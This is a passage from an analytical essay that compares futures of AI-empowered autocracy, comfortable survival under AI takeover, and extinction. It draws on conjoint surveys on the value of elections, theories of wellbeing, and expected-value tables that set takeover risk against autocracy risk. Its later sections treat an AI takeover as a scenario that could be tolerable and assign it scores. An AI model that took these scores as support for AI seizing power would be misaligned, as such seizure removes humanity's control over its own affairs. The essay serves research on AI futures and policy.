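Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never activated the software, and hardly any of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then encouraged one group to visit these sites, partly by paying them small amounts for correct answers to quizzes over four months. The students could find the answers on the Chinese-language site of the *New York Times*. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and nearly a quarter of those newly exposed to the uncensored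 internet later paid to keep their access. The encouraged students also learned more about censored events, trusted the government less, expected slower economic growth and were more likely to say they planned to leave China.

The students' lack of interest was genuine but easy to change. They had apparently assumed that foreign news wasn't worth the trouble, and a few months of reading it persuaded them otherwise. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such adaptive preferences, which have shrunk to fit what circumstances allow. As evidence of how people would behave, though, the experiment supports the optimists about stability, because students with a free way around the controls mostly didn't use it, and those who did read foreign news told their roommates only a little of what they learned. An autocrat with superintelligence could presumably also detect anyone sending out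 quizzes to encourage such reading.

The students were young, well educated and living in the capital, and may have been easier to interest in politics than most people. Their new opinions didn't necessarily make them better or worse off.

### The price of free elections

Asking people whether they like democracy is nearly useless for judging a rich autocracy, because they can say yes without giving anything up. In a conjoint experiment, each person instead chooses which of two imaginary societies they would rather live in. One might have free elections, no public health system and an income for them of 90% of the national average, while the other has no elections, public health care and an income of 125% of the average. A computer sets every feature at random, so over thousands of choices the differences other than elections average out. If people pick societies with elections 60% of the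 time and societies without them 40%, elections have raised the chance that people pick a society by 20 percentage points.

Researchers can then turn that effect into a price by comparing it with the effect of income:

price of elections = effect of free elections ÷ effect of an extra income equal to the national average

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, asked about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to rate seven pairs of hypothetical societies. From these ratings, they estimate that losing free elections would cancel out an income gain of 168% of the national average in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. People valued elections more than any other feature in the study, though the French valued public health insurance almost as highly, at 200%. In each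 country, a minority would rather live without elections.

Those prices are extrapolations, because incomes in the experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average. No participant chose between elections and a tripled income.

In a later study, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, the same three researchers (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) offered a much wider range of incomes and included an autocracy among the eight countries they surveyed. They surveyed about 2,000 people in most countries and fewer in Argentina and Singapore. The respondents in China and India lived in cities. Each person judged eight pairs of societies, which now also differed in how often people were afraid to walk alone at night.

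In China, people were 8.9 percentage points more likely to choose a society if it had free elections, and 33.9 points more likely if it offered extra income equal to the average. The ratio of these effects implies that free elections were worth 26% of average income to them. For Americans, the effects were 26.2 and 21.0 points, so free elections were worth 125% of average income.

| Country | Price of elections, from all choices (% of average income) | Price from ratings | Price from the first choice only | Extra nights without fear, out of 100, worth as much as elections |
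|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (urban) | 26 | 31 | 52 | 15 |
| Singapore | 43 | 49 | 114 | 15 |
| India (urban) | 58 | 61 | 145 | 23 |
| Philippines | 78 | 62 | 302 | 45 |
| South Africa | 96 | 70 | 154 | 60 |
| Mexico | 104 | 96 | 254 | 51 |
| United States | 125 | 110 | 216 | 46 |
| Argentina | 196 | 186 | 237 | 98 |

The abstract says the price Americans put on elections is about twice average income, which matches only the estimate from people's first choices. That estimate is less precise because it uses far fewer choices, and the Philippine figure could be off by hundreds of points. But people in every country put a higher price on elections when they are new to the task, and nobody knows whether their first or practised reactions are the better guide. The American price from ratings was twice as high in the 2023 study as in the later one, which might reflect a change in opinion or just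 the wider range of incomes. None of these estimates is reliable to within a factor of two.

However, people in China would give up the least money for elections on every measure, and the gap between China and the United States is too large for the method alone to explain. People in all eight countries valued income and safety fairly similarly but differed much more in how they valued elections. Country of residence accounted for over half of the variation in the value of elections that Adserà and colleagues could explain.

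Culture may be part of the reason, as Lee Kuan Yew would have said, and experience may be too. Few people in mainland China have ever voted in a competitive national election, and they have heard for decades that elections bring disorder. In the survey as a whole, people who thought their fellow citizens weren't ready for democracy valued it less. Chen and Yang's study of students shows that political opinions in China can shift quite quickly when people get different information.

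Some Chinese respondents may also have been wary of showing support for free elections. A conjoint experiment gives them some cover, since they can claim to have picked a society for its income, but a nervous person might still avoid the one with free elections. If so, the 26% estimate is too low. However, the Chinese sample didn't match the population closely, and reweighting it by age, sex and education lowers the estimate to about 18%.

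The study puts average urban income in China at 5,000 yuan a month, so a price of 26% of income for the vote is roughly $2,200 a year. The American price is about $90,000 a year. An autocrat who paid everyone $50,000 would be offering the average Chinese respondent many times what they seem to want for their vote. For the average American, $50,000 would be a pay cut, because the study puts average American income at $72,000.

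### Safety and health

People seem more willing to give up elections for safety than for money. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* estimates that people in China and Singapore value the vote as much as 15 extra nights without fear out of every 100. The equivalent is 46 nights in the United States and almost all 100 in Argentina.

In *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025) ran a similar experiment in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Their imaginary countries differed in ten ways, including national wealth, personal wealth, health care, corruption and the treatment of minorities. People mostly preferred a country with free and fair elections, even when it was poorer or more corrupt than one without them. The exception was safety, where people generally chose a very safe country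 without elections over a very dangerous one with them.

Chu and colleagues studied elections, civil liberties and checks on the government's power separately. People valued all three, but they were more willing to give up liberties and checks than elections, sometimes for economic gains as well as for safety. A light-touch autocracy would therefore take away elections, the part of political freedom that people in these surveys were least willing to give up.

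Chu and colleagues found little difference among their six countries and take this as evidence against the "Asian values" argument, whereas Adserà and colleagues found large differences between Asia and the Americas. Chu and colleagues did not include China, where people wanted the least income to go without a vote. But both teams surveyed Indians and Americans, so the choice of countries can't fully explain the disagreement. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because people who want more than half an average income to go without a vote, as urban Indians did, could still refuse the smaller gains in the survey by Chu and colleagues.

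Another survey, described in The Diplomat (2021), found that people in both mainland China and Hong Kong strongly preferred a state that could get things done, even though Hong Kong's people had more experience of political freedom. This preference was only slightly weaker when the survey wasn't about a crisis.

An autocrat with superintelligence could offer almost perfect safety from other citizens. If drones stopped every mugging, a ninety-year-old woman could walk home at midnight, and many people would apparently give up their vote for that. But the surveys measure fear of walking alone at night, not fear of the police. In a repressive autocracy, she might be safe from robbers and still be afraid to talk on the way home. A free society with the same technology could also stop muggings, so safety favours the autocrat only in comparison with societies that lack it.

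People may value extra years of health even more than safe streets, but the conjoint studies vary only whether a society has public health care, not how long people live. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It estimates how much people value 126 aspects of life, using over a million online choices between small improvements in them, made by 3,358 people. Steigman (2025), in *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy*, illustrates the idea by asking whether a person would give up the ability to climb a flight of stairs to be sure that their country upheld democratic freedoms.

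The respondents put the most weight on their family's wellbeing, their financial security and their health. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that theories of wellbeing may put too much emphasis on abstract things such as happiness and life satisfaction, which is a reason to be cautious about the ladder scores too. An autocrat with superintelligence could do a great deal for the three things people valued most. But the estimates give the value of one more point on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who already feels fairly free may care little about becoming slightly freer but very much about losing political freedom altogether.

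### Permanent rule and much larger incomes

Participants in the eight-country experiment saw incomes of up to about 2.8 times the national average. In urban China, $50,000 a year would be nearly six times the average. Additional income had mostly stopped mattering to participants well below that level. Raising income from half the average to the average made a society noticeably more attractive, but raising it from twice the average to two and a half times made hardly any difference.

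The simple price assumes that every extra dollar counts equally, so it becomes misleading at high incomes. Adserà and colleagues also fitted a curve that lets extra income matter less and less. For Americans, the curve levels off at a little over twice the average income. Moving from the average to that point would make an American about 19 percentage points more likely to choose a society, but free elections are worth 26 points, so on this curve no raise would make up for losing them. For the average Chinese respondent, a similar rise is worth about 31 points and elections only 9, so a raise of roughly a fifth would be enough. Although the curve is unreliable beyond the incomes respondents were shown, it suggests that making everyone very rich might persuade most Chinese respondents, but not most Americans, to give up free elections.

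These results support Rawls's view that money matters less to people as they grow richer, but not his view that liberty matters more to them. In the experiment, elections were about as attractive in societies where the respondent would be rich as in those where they would be poor. The amount of money respondents would give up for elections rose with their income in the hypothetical society only because money mattered less to them. Respondents' actual incomes give Rawls slightly more support, since those from richer households valued elections somewhat more than those from poorer households in the same country.

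The survey also told respondents what they would earn in each society, so those who chose the autocracy were choosing a guaranteed income, although a real autocrat could stop paying it. Adserà and colleagues argue that their method mostly captures how much people value elections for their own sake, because the survey varies income, health care and inequality separately. If so, the estimates leave out much of what the vote is worth as protection for everything else, though some respondents may have considered that protection anyway.

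The description of a society without free elections also did not say that they could never come back. Someone from South Korea or Taiwan would know of a dictatorship that ended, and could accept a few decades without a vote in the hope that their children would have one. Accepting an autocrat whom nobody can remove would mean giving up the vote for everyone who will ever live under him. Someone who would sell their own vote for a quarter of an average income might want much more to sell their grandchildren's, or might refuse.

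In the experiment, each person chooses a society that nobody else has to live in. In a real country, if most people accepted the autocrat's money in exchange for elections, everyone else would lose their elections too, including people who would not have given them up for any amount.

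## How theories of wellbeing rank the futures

A person who would give up elections for a quarter of an average income might still be worse off afterwards. Surveys can't settle this, because people sometimes want things that do them no good, and philosophers disagree about whether getting what you want is good for you at all. The usual classification comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984), which divides theories of what makes a life go best for the person living it into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The capability approach developed separately, among people who wanted a better measure of poverty than income.

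All of these theories judge lives, so a ranking of futures needs a person to apply them to. Take the ninety-year-old woman, who has decades of good health ahead of her unless something kills her. Extinction means that she dies soon. Survival without power means, for now, a comfortable life under AI systems that she can't vote out, because any theory would give a poor score to a takeover that left her in misery. (How to count the people who would otherwise have been born later is a problem for population ethics, and none of these theories solves it.)

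### Hedonism

For a hedonist, only the woman's experiences matter to how well her life goes. Pleasant ones make it better and painful ones make it worse. Parfit pointed out that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no single feeling in common. He suggested counting as a pleasure any experience that a person wants while having it. One of his examples was Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. By the same reasoning, a dissident who would rather lie awake worrying about her country than take a sleeping pill may be better off awake.

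Lack of freedom therefore lowers the woman's wellbeing only when she feels it, for example as fear of the police, boredom with the approved news, or humiliation at having to flatter an official. A light-touch autocracy would cause little of this, so it scores very high. A comfortable life under AI also scores very high, and the two scores are identical if her days feel the same in both.

For a hedonist, repression lowers a person's wellbeing to the extent that it frightens her. Suppose each pleasant waking hour adds 1 point and each fearful one subtracts 3. Her life is then worth living as long as she spends less than a quarter of her waking hours in fear, and extinction ranks last because it would take away the good hours she had left. If she spends more than a quarter of them in fear, a hedonist has to say that she would be better off dead.

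A hedonist puts the free, aligned future first only if people are happier in it, and a ruler with superintelligence might be able to end his subjects' fear without removing its cause. Huxley (1932), in *Brave New World*, described a state that does this. It conditions people before birth for their work, and a drug called soma relieves any bad mood that remains. Mustapha Mond, who governs Western Europe, explains that people are happy because "they never want what they can't get". To keep them happy, the state has given up great art, free scientific research and religion.

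Mond also describes an experiment on Cyprus, where the state settled 22,000 members of the cleverest caste and left them to govern themselves. They schemed to avoid the dull jobs, and within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 of them had died, the survivors asked for their old rulers back. This argument for hierarchy would not help an autocrat with superintelligence, because machines could do the dull jobs.

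Mond's opponent John, who grew up outside the system, claims the right to be unhappy. Mond replies that this includes the right to cancer, typhoid and hunger, and Huxley has John accept all of them. In real futures, freedom doesn't have to bring these harms, because a free society with the same medicine would cure cancer too. A hedonist can also criticise Mond's state for suppressing research that might have found greater pleasures. The hardest case for hedonism is one where the conditioning works perfectly and free people sometimes worry about elections, because a hedonist would then have to rank Mond's subjects above the free people.

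The best-known argument against hedonism is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Suppose scientists could give you any experiences you liked by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you wouldn't know about the tank. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. In his view, they also want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. In a 1989 version, he added that people want to make real, free choices, not just appear to.

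Nozick's remark about free choice bears on autocracy, but the woman isn't in a tank. Her friends exist, and she really does grow the tomatoes in her garden. Someone could accept everything Nozick wrote about contact with reality and still rate her life very highly, because she lacks only a say over her rulers and some everyday liberties, while someone in the tank loses nearly everything. His thought experiment is closer to one of Greenblatt's scenarios, in which an AI scans the brains of takeover survivors and keeps them running as software.

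Experiments have also weakened the argument. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) found that 84% of students preferred reality to the machine. But about a third of those students gave reasons that ignored the terms of the thought experiment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. A typical one was that the machine might break down. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) argues that many people may just be reluctant to leave the life they have, a tendency known as status quo bias. In an earlier experiment, De Brigard told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave, and only 13% chose reality.

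That figure exaggerates the effect. It comes from three of 24 students, and the real life they could return to was in a maximum-security prison. When De Brigard didn't describe real life, about half wanted to leave the machine. People do seem to care about reality, though less than the original 84% suggests.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. A small majority, 55%, thought the stranger should choose the machine for good. Comparing this result with an earlier, slightly differently worded run comes close to testing the value of free choice. Students in the earlier run were told that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while those in the later run were told that it only felt that way. Just over 60% of the earlier group chose the machine for the stranger. With samples of 124 and 77, a gap of five points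 could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the students put much value on real choices, at least in a stranger's life.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that made life more pleasant but left the user's view of the world intact. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A ruler might therefore meet much less resistance if he offered his subjects a pill like this instead of the machine.

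Other philosophers compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine, instead of asking whether people would plug in. Most people judge the real one better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer answer that the real life also does some good for others, so people may be judging how moral it is rather than how well it goes for the person. A voter's life could look better than a subject's for the same reason, because voters can help protect one another.

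None of this proves hedonism, and Weijers concluded that the fairest version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence either way. But people in democracies would be leaving the life they know, which makes their horror at a comfortable autocracy less reliable as evidence. People who grew up contented under an autocrat might recoil from elections just as strongly.

### Desire theory

According to desire theory, the woman's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. Parfit gives the example of someone who wants not to be deceived. If other people deceive her and she never finds out, a hedonist sees no harm, while a desire theorist says her life has gone worse. The same goes for a subject of the autocrat who wants honest news and trusts a newspaper full of lies.

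Parfit thought that only desires about one's own life should count. Otherwise, if you met a stranger with a fatal disease and hoped they would be cured, their recovery would make your own life go better even if you never heard of it, which seems wrong. But under an autocrat, the restriction has the odd result that the woman's wish for a vote of her own counts, while her wish for the release of prisoners she has never met doesn't, however strong it is. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, finds the restriction too tight because it also implies that a devoted fan gains nothing when their team wins. If the fan does gain, then a patriot can presumably benefit from their country's freedom too.

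In the simplest version of the theory, a future is better the more it satisfies people's actual desires. Surveys suggest that most people care more about health, security and their families than about anything political, so a light-touch autocracy scores high. A comfortable life under AI scores about the same, unless the woman minds being ruled by machines. Repression frustrates many more of her desires, and extinction frustrates nearly all of them.

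National life satisfaction scores may be a better measure of wellbeing under desire theory than under hedonism. Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that judging people's lives by their life satisfaction amounts to judging those lives by what the people want overall. If so, the United Arab Emirates' high score means that an autocracy can do well on desire theory, even if nobody has measured how pleasant daily life is for its people.

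However, the woman's wants may have shrunk to fit what the ruler allows. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster illustrates such adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster argues that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy people, so their satisfaction couldn't guide a government's choices.

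If his subjects want elections, an autocrat with superintelligence could hold elections, or he could use schools, entertainment and AI companions to stop people wanting them. If wellbeing consists in getting what you actually want, his subjects do equally well either way.

Adapting isn't always a loss. A footballer who takes up the piano after a bad injury may come to love it, and nobody would call that love fake. To distinguish such cases from harmful adaptation, a philosopher can ask whether people would stand by a preference once they knew how they had acquired it. The footballer would, but so would Mond's subjects, because they have been conditioned to approve of how their preferences were formed.

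Some desire theorists instead judge wellbeing by what people would want if they were well informed. The Beijing students who read foreign news for a few months trusted the government less afterwards, so their earlier lack of interest was a poor guide to what they would have wanted if they had known more.

Switching from actual to informed desires can reverse a ranking. A repressive autocracy might train its people to love surveillance, while people in a light-touch one still grumble that they can't vote. The repressive state is better for its people if we count actual desires, because fewer of them go unmet. It is probably worse if we count informed desires, since few people who understood the training and knew the alternatives would choose to live there.

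But informed people might not want freedom. Parfit discusses a man, imagined by Rawls, who knows that he could do important mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. On a desire theory, counting grass could be the best life for him. Likewise, a life of obedience could be best for a well-informed person who liked taking orders.

Parfit also imagined a harmless drug, free for life, that makes you crave another dose every morning. If every satisfied desire counts, the addiction makes your life better. He thought this absurd and preferred to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it as a whole. On that view, a state that bred cravings for its own television programmes would do its people no good by satisfying them. Heathwood is less troubled by the drug, and compares a pleasant, harmless craving that people can always satisfy to a taste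 for morning coffee.

The desire theory has most trouble with people who are free now and would come to love the regime later. Heathwood describes a billionaire who offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career that don't interest you. He will also give you a drug that gradually makes you want all of it. You would satisfy more desires there than in your present life. The move would be terrible judged by what you want now, but very good for you judged by what you would want afterwards.

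Parfit would judge each life by the desires the person has while living it, because using only actual desires leads to contradictions. Suppose you stay at home to read *King Lear* and are glad you did, but would also have been glad if you had gone to a party instead. Judged only by your actual desires, staying home would seem better if you stayed and the party would seem better if you went, but each evening can't be better than the other.

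Heathwood agrees, and accepts that the new life would be better for the person who took it. But he would turn it down himself, and doesn't think this would be irrational. By this reasoning, a citizen of a democracy could admit that she would be better off under an autocrat who reshaped her desires, and still reasonably fight him. Her granddaughter, born under his rule, would have no earlier desires to compare with the ones he gave her.

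### Objective list theory

An objective list theorist holds that some things are good or bad for the woman whatever she wants or feels. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Freedom isn't among them, but his examples of bad things include manipulation, deception and "being deprived of liberty or dignity". John Finnis's seven basic goods include friendship, play and the ability to direct one's own life sensibly, but he doesn't list political freedom separately. James Griffin's list includes both autonomy and liberty.

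A light-touch autocracy's score depends on whether autonomy is on the list, how much weight it gets, and whether other goods can make up for its absence. The invented scores below, each out of 10, compare the woman with a free citizen in 2026 who has worse medicine.

| Good | Woman under a light-touch autocrat | Free citizen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 6 |
| Friends and family | 8 | 7 |
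| Enjoyment | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 8 |
| Total without autonomy | 30 | 26 |
| Total with autonomy | 34 | 34 |
| Total with autonomy counted twice | 38 | 42 |

No experiment can show which total is right. In a free future with aligned AI, where medicine would be as good as under the autocrat, the citizen would be better off than under the autocrat on any list of goods that included autonomy.

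These totals also let plenty of health make up for a shortage of freedom. A theorist might instead hold that a good life requires at least 5 points on everything. On that view, the woman doesn't have a good life even if she lives to 200, though she is still better off than dead. To rank her life as equal to extinction, the theorist would have to claim that life without political freedom has no value. That would mean that nearly everyone who ever lived under a king or an emperor had a worthless life.

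Autonomy covers more than political freedom. In Joseph Raz's account, an autonomous person needs the mental ability to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A light-touch ruler could offer more careers and hobbies than any democracy does now, and losing one vote among millions makes little difference to how a person can live. He would do worse on independence, because his AI could manipulate people without their noticing and nobody could found an opposition party. But an AI government could do equally well or badly on all of this, so autonomy gives an objective list theorist no reason to prefer a human autocrat to an AI one.

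Futures are harder to compare when one offers longer lives. Parfit thought that fifty superb years made a better life than any number of years barely worth living. Heathwood argues for the longer life in small steps. Living twice as long at about 95% of the quality is surely an improvement, and after enough such steps, the drab life that Parfit rejected comes out better. But it takes 45 steps to bring the quality down to a tenth, by which point the life lasts nearly two quadrillion years, so people's intuitions about it may be unreliable. A choice between 80 free years and 160 under an autocrat is easier to imagine. If the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years, the longer life is better as long as each of its years is more than half as good as a free year.

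Objective list theories look least plausible when applied to someone who lacks a good and doesn't miss it. It sounds arrogant to tell a contented subject that her life is going badly because she is shut out of politics, which bores her. Parfit mentioned a compromise, on which things like knowledge and love benefit a person only if she has them and strongly wants them. Soma would then be nearly worthless, because its pleasure has no worthwhile object. But a vote would also do little for someone who didn't want one, so a subject with real friends and interests could have an excellent life without one.

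### The capability approach

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) borrows an example from Sen to show why the capability approach measures what people are able to do and not just what they do. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Similarly, a woman who never criticises the government because she has no complaints is still unfree if criticism would put her in prison.

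In *Development as Freedom*, Sen argued that freedom matters to development in two ways. It is part of development itself, so a country that silences people is less developed in that respect, whatever its income. It is also a means to development, since people with schools, credit, a free press and a vote can get more of everything else. To separate the two, he imagined a dictator who ordered people to take exactly the jobs and goods they would have chosen in a free market. They would have the same jobs and goods as in the free market, but not the freedom to choose them.

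His historical example is American slavery. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slaves consumed about as much as free farm workers did. Yet slaves ran away, and after emancipation, planters who offered more than twice the slaves' former income mostly failed to get freed people back into work gangs. Critics have disputed the estimates. Slaves were also escaping from whippings and the sale of their children, so the example doesn't isolate how much they valued freedom over material comfort.

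An autocrat with superintelligent AI would weaken Sen's argument that freedom is a means to welfare, because he could build clinics and prevent famines without a free press. Sen's claim that freedom is part of a developed society would still stand, but Sen set no fixed list of capabilities or weights, and Nussbaum reports that he believes some tragic choices have no correct ranking. Someone following Sen would probably rank a light-touch autocracy below a free society and above extinction, but might refuse to say how much health makes up for a police state.

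Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including living a life of normal length, health, thought, emotion, play and control over one's environment. This last capability has a political side, the ability to take part effectively in the choices that govern one's life, and a material side that covers property, work and freedom from unjustified searches. She holds that a just society has to bring every citizen above an ample threshold on all ten, and that it can't make up for a shortfall on one with more of another, or with money. In the Singapore Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, she observed that people can be reasonably well off and still be deeply lacking in political rights.

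A light-touch autocracy would fall short of Nussbaum's list in more ways than denying the vote. Nussbaum includes freedom of expression in the capability for thought, and freedom of assembly and political speech in affiliation, the ability to live with others as an equal. The woman can't publish criticism of the ruler or found a party, so she is below the threshold on at least three of the ten capabilities. Arguably she is also below it on a fourth, bodily integrity, which includes moving freely from place to place, because she can't leave the country. Nussbaum says that feeding people well while giving them no part in planning their own health and nutrition is like the way adults look after infants.

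Nussbaum also adopts Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's idea that people need to be able to count on having their capabilities in future. Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat, first depended on a loan from her brothers, who could demand it back at any time. Her later loan from a women's organisation was secure as long as she kept up the payments. A pension from an autocrat resembles the brothers' loan, because he could withdraw it whenever he liked. Nussbaum adds that a government can't provide this security by tricking people into feeling safe, which would rule out much of what Mond does.

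An AI government would fall short on the same capabilities. None of the four futures would therefore be just, but they needn't be equally bad. Nussbaum points out that one option can be clearly better even when every option wrongs somebody. In a play by Aeschylus, Eteocles does a terrible thing by choosing to kill his brother, but the destruction of his city would have been worse. Extinction ranks last because it takes away all ten capabilities.

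Nussbaum's capabilities approach is hardest to defend to people who say they don't want the missing capability. She doesn't let existing preferences decide, because oppression can distort them, so a contented majority couldn't lower the threshold by saying it was happy. She can answer that a capability only gives people an option, so someone with the right to vote can still choose not to. Other critics think the approach is too undemanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports Alison Jaggar's objection that Nussbaum doesn't look closely enough at unequal power, which would be a serious gap in any judgement of an autocracy.

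### The rankings compared

The table ranks the four outcomes, again assuming that survivors of an AI takeover live comfortably. It leaves out the free, aligned future, which comes first on most of these theories. An autocracy with sufficiently contented subjects could equal or beat the free future on hedonism and the actual-desire version of desire theory.

| Theory | Light-touch autocracy | Repressive autocracy | Comfortable survival under AI | Extinction |
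|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Joint first: pleasant days, little fear | Third: fear spoils many days | Joint first: days feel the same | Last, unless fear outweighs pleasure |
| Desire theory, actual desires | Joint first: most wants met | Third, or higher if the state has reshaped people's wants | Joint first: the same wants met | Last: ends nearly every plan |
| Desire theory, informed desires | Joint first: many would miss the vote but still want to live | Third: few would knowingly choose it | Joint first, unless people mind who rules them | Last for most people |
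| Objective list, other goods can make up for lost freedom | Joint first: health and friendship outweigh the loss | Third: less privacy and less honest knowledge | Joint first: same goods, same loss | Last: no goods at all |
| Objective list, no value without political freedom | Tied: no say over rulers | Tied: no say over rulers | Tied: no say over rulers | Tied: nobody left |
| Capability approach, Nussbaum's version | Joint first: short on voting, speech and assembly | Third: also short on conscience, privacy and freedom from fear | Joint first: short on political control | Last: all ten capabilities gone |

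Most of these theories rank extinction below a comfortable autocracy, provided that life there is worth living. But some people would sincerely rather die than live as subjects, and a desire theorist who goes by their strongest wish about their lives has to rank extinction higher for them. Their preference is still a poor guide to what is good for everybody else, whom extinction would also kill. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus deny that death harms the person who dies, because nobody is left to suffer the harm. They can't say that extinction would be worse for anyone than life under the autocrat, though they could still regret a world with nobody in it.

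Theories of wellbeing disagree about heavy repression. A hedonist judges it by how often people are afraid, while for a desire theorist who goes by actual desires, the verdict depends on whether the state has taught people to like their situation. Nussbaum would condemn a police state even if everyone in it were cheerful. This disagreement hardly matters in a dictatorship that rules by terror, because frightened people do badly on every theory that distinguishes between the outcomes. Superintelligence might let a ruler use much gentler methods, and the disagreement grows as the methods become gentler.

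Judged by autonomy alone, life under an autocrat is no better or worse than life under a ruling AI. If a machine replaced the autocrat and the woman's income, doctors and laws stayed the same, she would still have no say. Someone who also cares about equal standing among people might prefer the AI, because every human being would be equally powerless under it, whereas an autocrat's subjects live beneath another person. Mond, for example, can read Shakespeare, which he forbids to everyone else, because he makes the laws and can break them. Others would hate to see humanity lose control of its own affairs, even to a kind machine.

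The forecasts affect the ranking more than the choice of theory does. If an AI takeover killed about half of all people, as Greenblatt guesses, and the autocrat killed nobody, a light-touch autocracy would rank higher on every theory in the table except the one that ranks all four outcomes equally. But if the autocrat was repressive and the AI left everyone alive and comfortable, the AI would usually rank higher. So two people who accept the same theory can rank an autocrat and an AI differently because they disagree about how each would behave.

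### Justice and rights

Wellbeing isn't the only thing that matters in judging a government. Heathwood distinguishes how well a life goes for the person living it from moral questions. A ruler can wrong people without making their lives worse. Suppose he secretly reads the woman's letters for thirty years and never acts on what he learns. A hedonist can hold that she lost no wellbeing and still agree with everyone else that he had no right to read them.

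Theories of wellbeing also don't determine how gains and losses should be distributed. Total wellbeing can be high because millions are comfortable, even while a few thousand are in camps. Nussbaum insists on treating each person as an end. She describes the violation of a basic entitlement as a special kind of harm, which nobody in a fully just society would have to bear and which higher incomes for everyone else don't cancel.

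Citizens' consent may not make permanent autocracy just. Suppose most citizens voted to give an autocrat permanent power in exchange for very long lives, and all of them were better off afterwards by their own standards. Nussbaum thinks nearly everyone who uses the capability approach would ban slavery even if a majority favoured it, and even if people entered it by voluntary contract. Someone who thinks the same about permanent autocracy could call the vote unjust without showing that it made anyone's life worse.

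## How much takeover risk each ranking would justify

Working out how much danger is worth accepting to avoid the worse futures requires at least rough numbers, because a ranking only puts the futures in order.

Give the free, aligned future a score of 1, the autocrat-controlled future a score of *a*, and an AI takeover a score of *m*, which must be below 1. Suppose for simplicity that one of these three will happen, and that the chances of the autocracy and the takeover are *A* and *T*. Then:

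expected value = 1 − *A*(1 − *a*) − *T*(1 − *m*)

gain from cutting *A* by *q* and raising *T* by *p* = *q*(1 − *a*) − *p*(1 − *m*)

The gain is positive, and the action is worth taking, only if *p*/*q* is less than (1 − *a*)/(1 − *m*). Here 1 − *a* is the loss from getting an autocrat rather than a free future, and 1 − *m* is the loss from getting a takeover rather than a free future.

*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, scores futures by comparing them with gambles. If extinction counts as 0, a score of 0.8 means only that getting a future for certain is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the top-scoring future and a 20% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks the ninety-year-old woman's world is better than that gamble should score it above 0.8.

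### Four pairs of scores

The table gives the most takeover risk worth adding in return for a cut of 10 percentage points in the chance of autocracy.

| View of the outcomes | *a* | *m* | Most added takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy is nearly as good as the free future, and a takeover is worth nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 2 points |
| Autocracy wastes most of what a free future would achieve | 0.1 | 0 | 9 points |
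| Autocracy and takeover are equally bad | Same as *m* | Same as *a* | 10 points |
| Autocracy is worse than extinction | −0.5 | 0 | 15 points |

A score of 0.8 fits people who expect a light-touch autocracy and judge it by how well its subjects live. Alexander concluded in his Astral Codex Ten post that survival matters far more than who is in charge, which may imply an even higher score. At 0.95, the limit would be half a point.

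The score of 0.1 fits the view of OscarD, who thinks a future led by the Chinese Communist Party would miss most of its possible value. He gives no figure either, so 0.1 is only one way to interpret "most".

People who care only about whether anyone can remove the rulers have no reason to prefer an autocrat to an AI. They should accept up to one point of takeover risk for each point of autocracy risk removed, whether they score both outcomes at 0.7 or at −2. Tom Davidson, who suspects that a human who seized power would be worse than an AI, should accept more than one point. With *a* at 0.4 and *m* at 0.5, the limit is 12 points.

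A negative score fits someone who expects the fear and cruelty of Orwell's *1984* to last forever. If lowering the chance of autocracy by 10 points raises the chance of takeover by 15, a free future becomes 5 points less likely. Only someone who would rather see humanity die out than live under such a regime could accept that trade.

All these scores are guesses that depend on forecasts and theories of wellbeing. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that about half the people alive today would survive a takeover, zero is probably too low a score for how it would affect them. If the survivors lived as well as a light-touch autocrat's subjects, *m* would be about 0.4, and the limit in the first row would rise from 2 points to 3.3.

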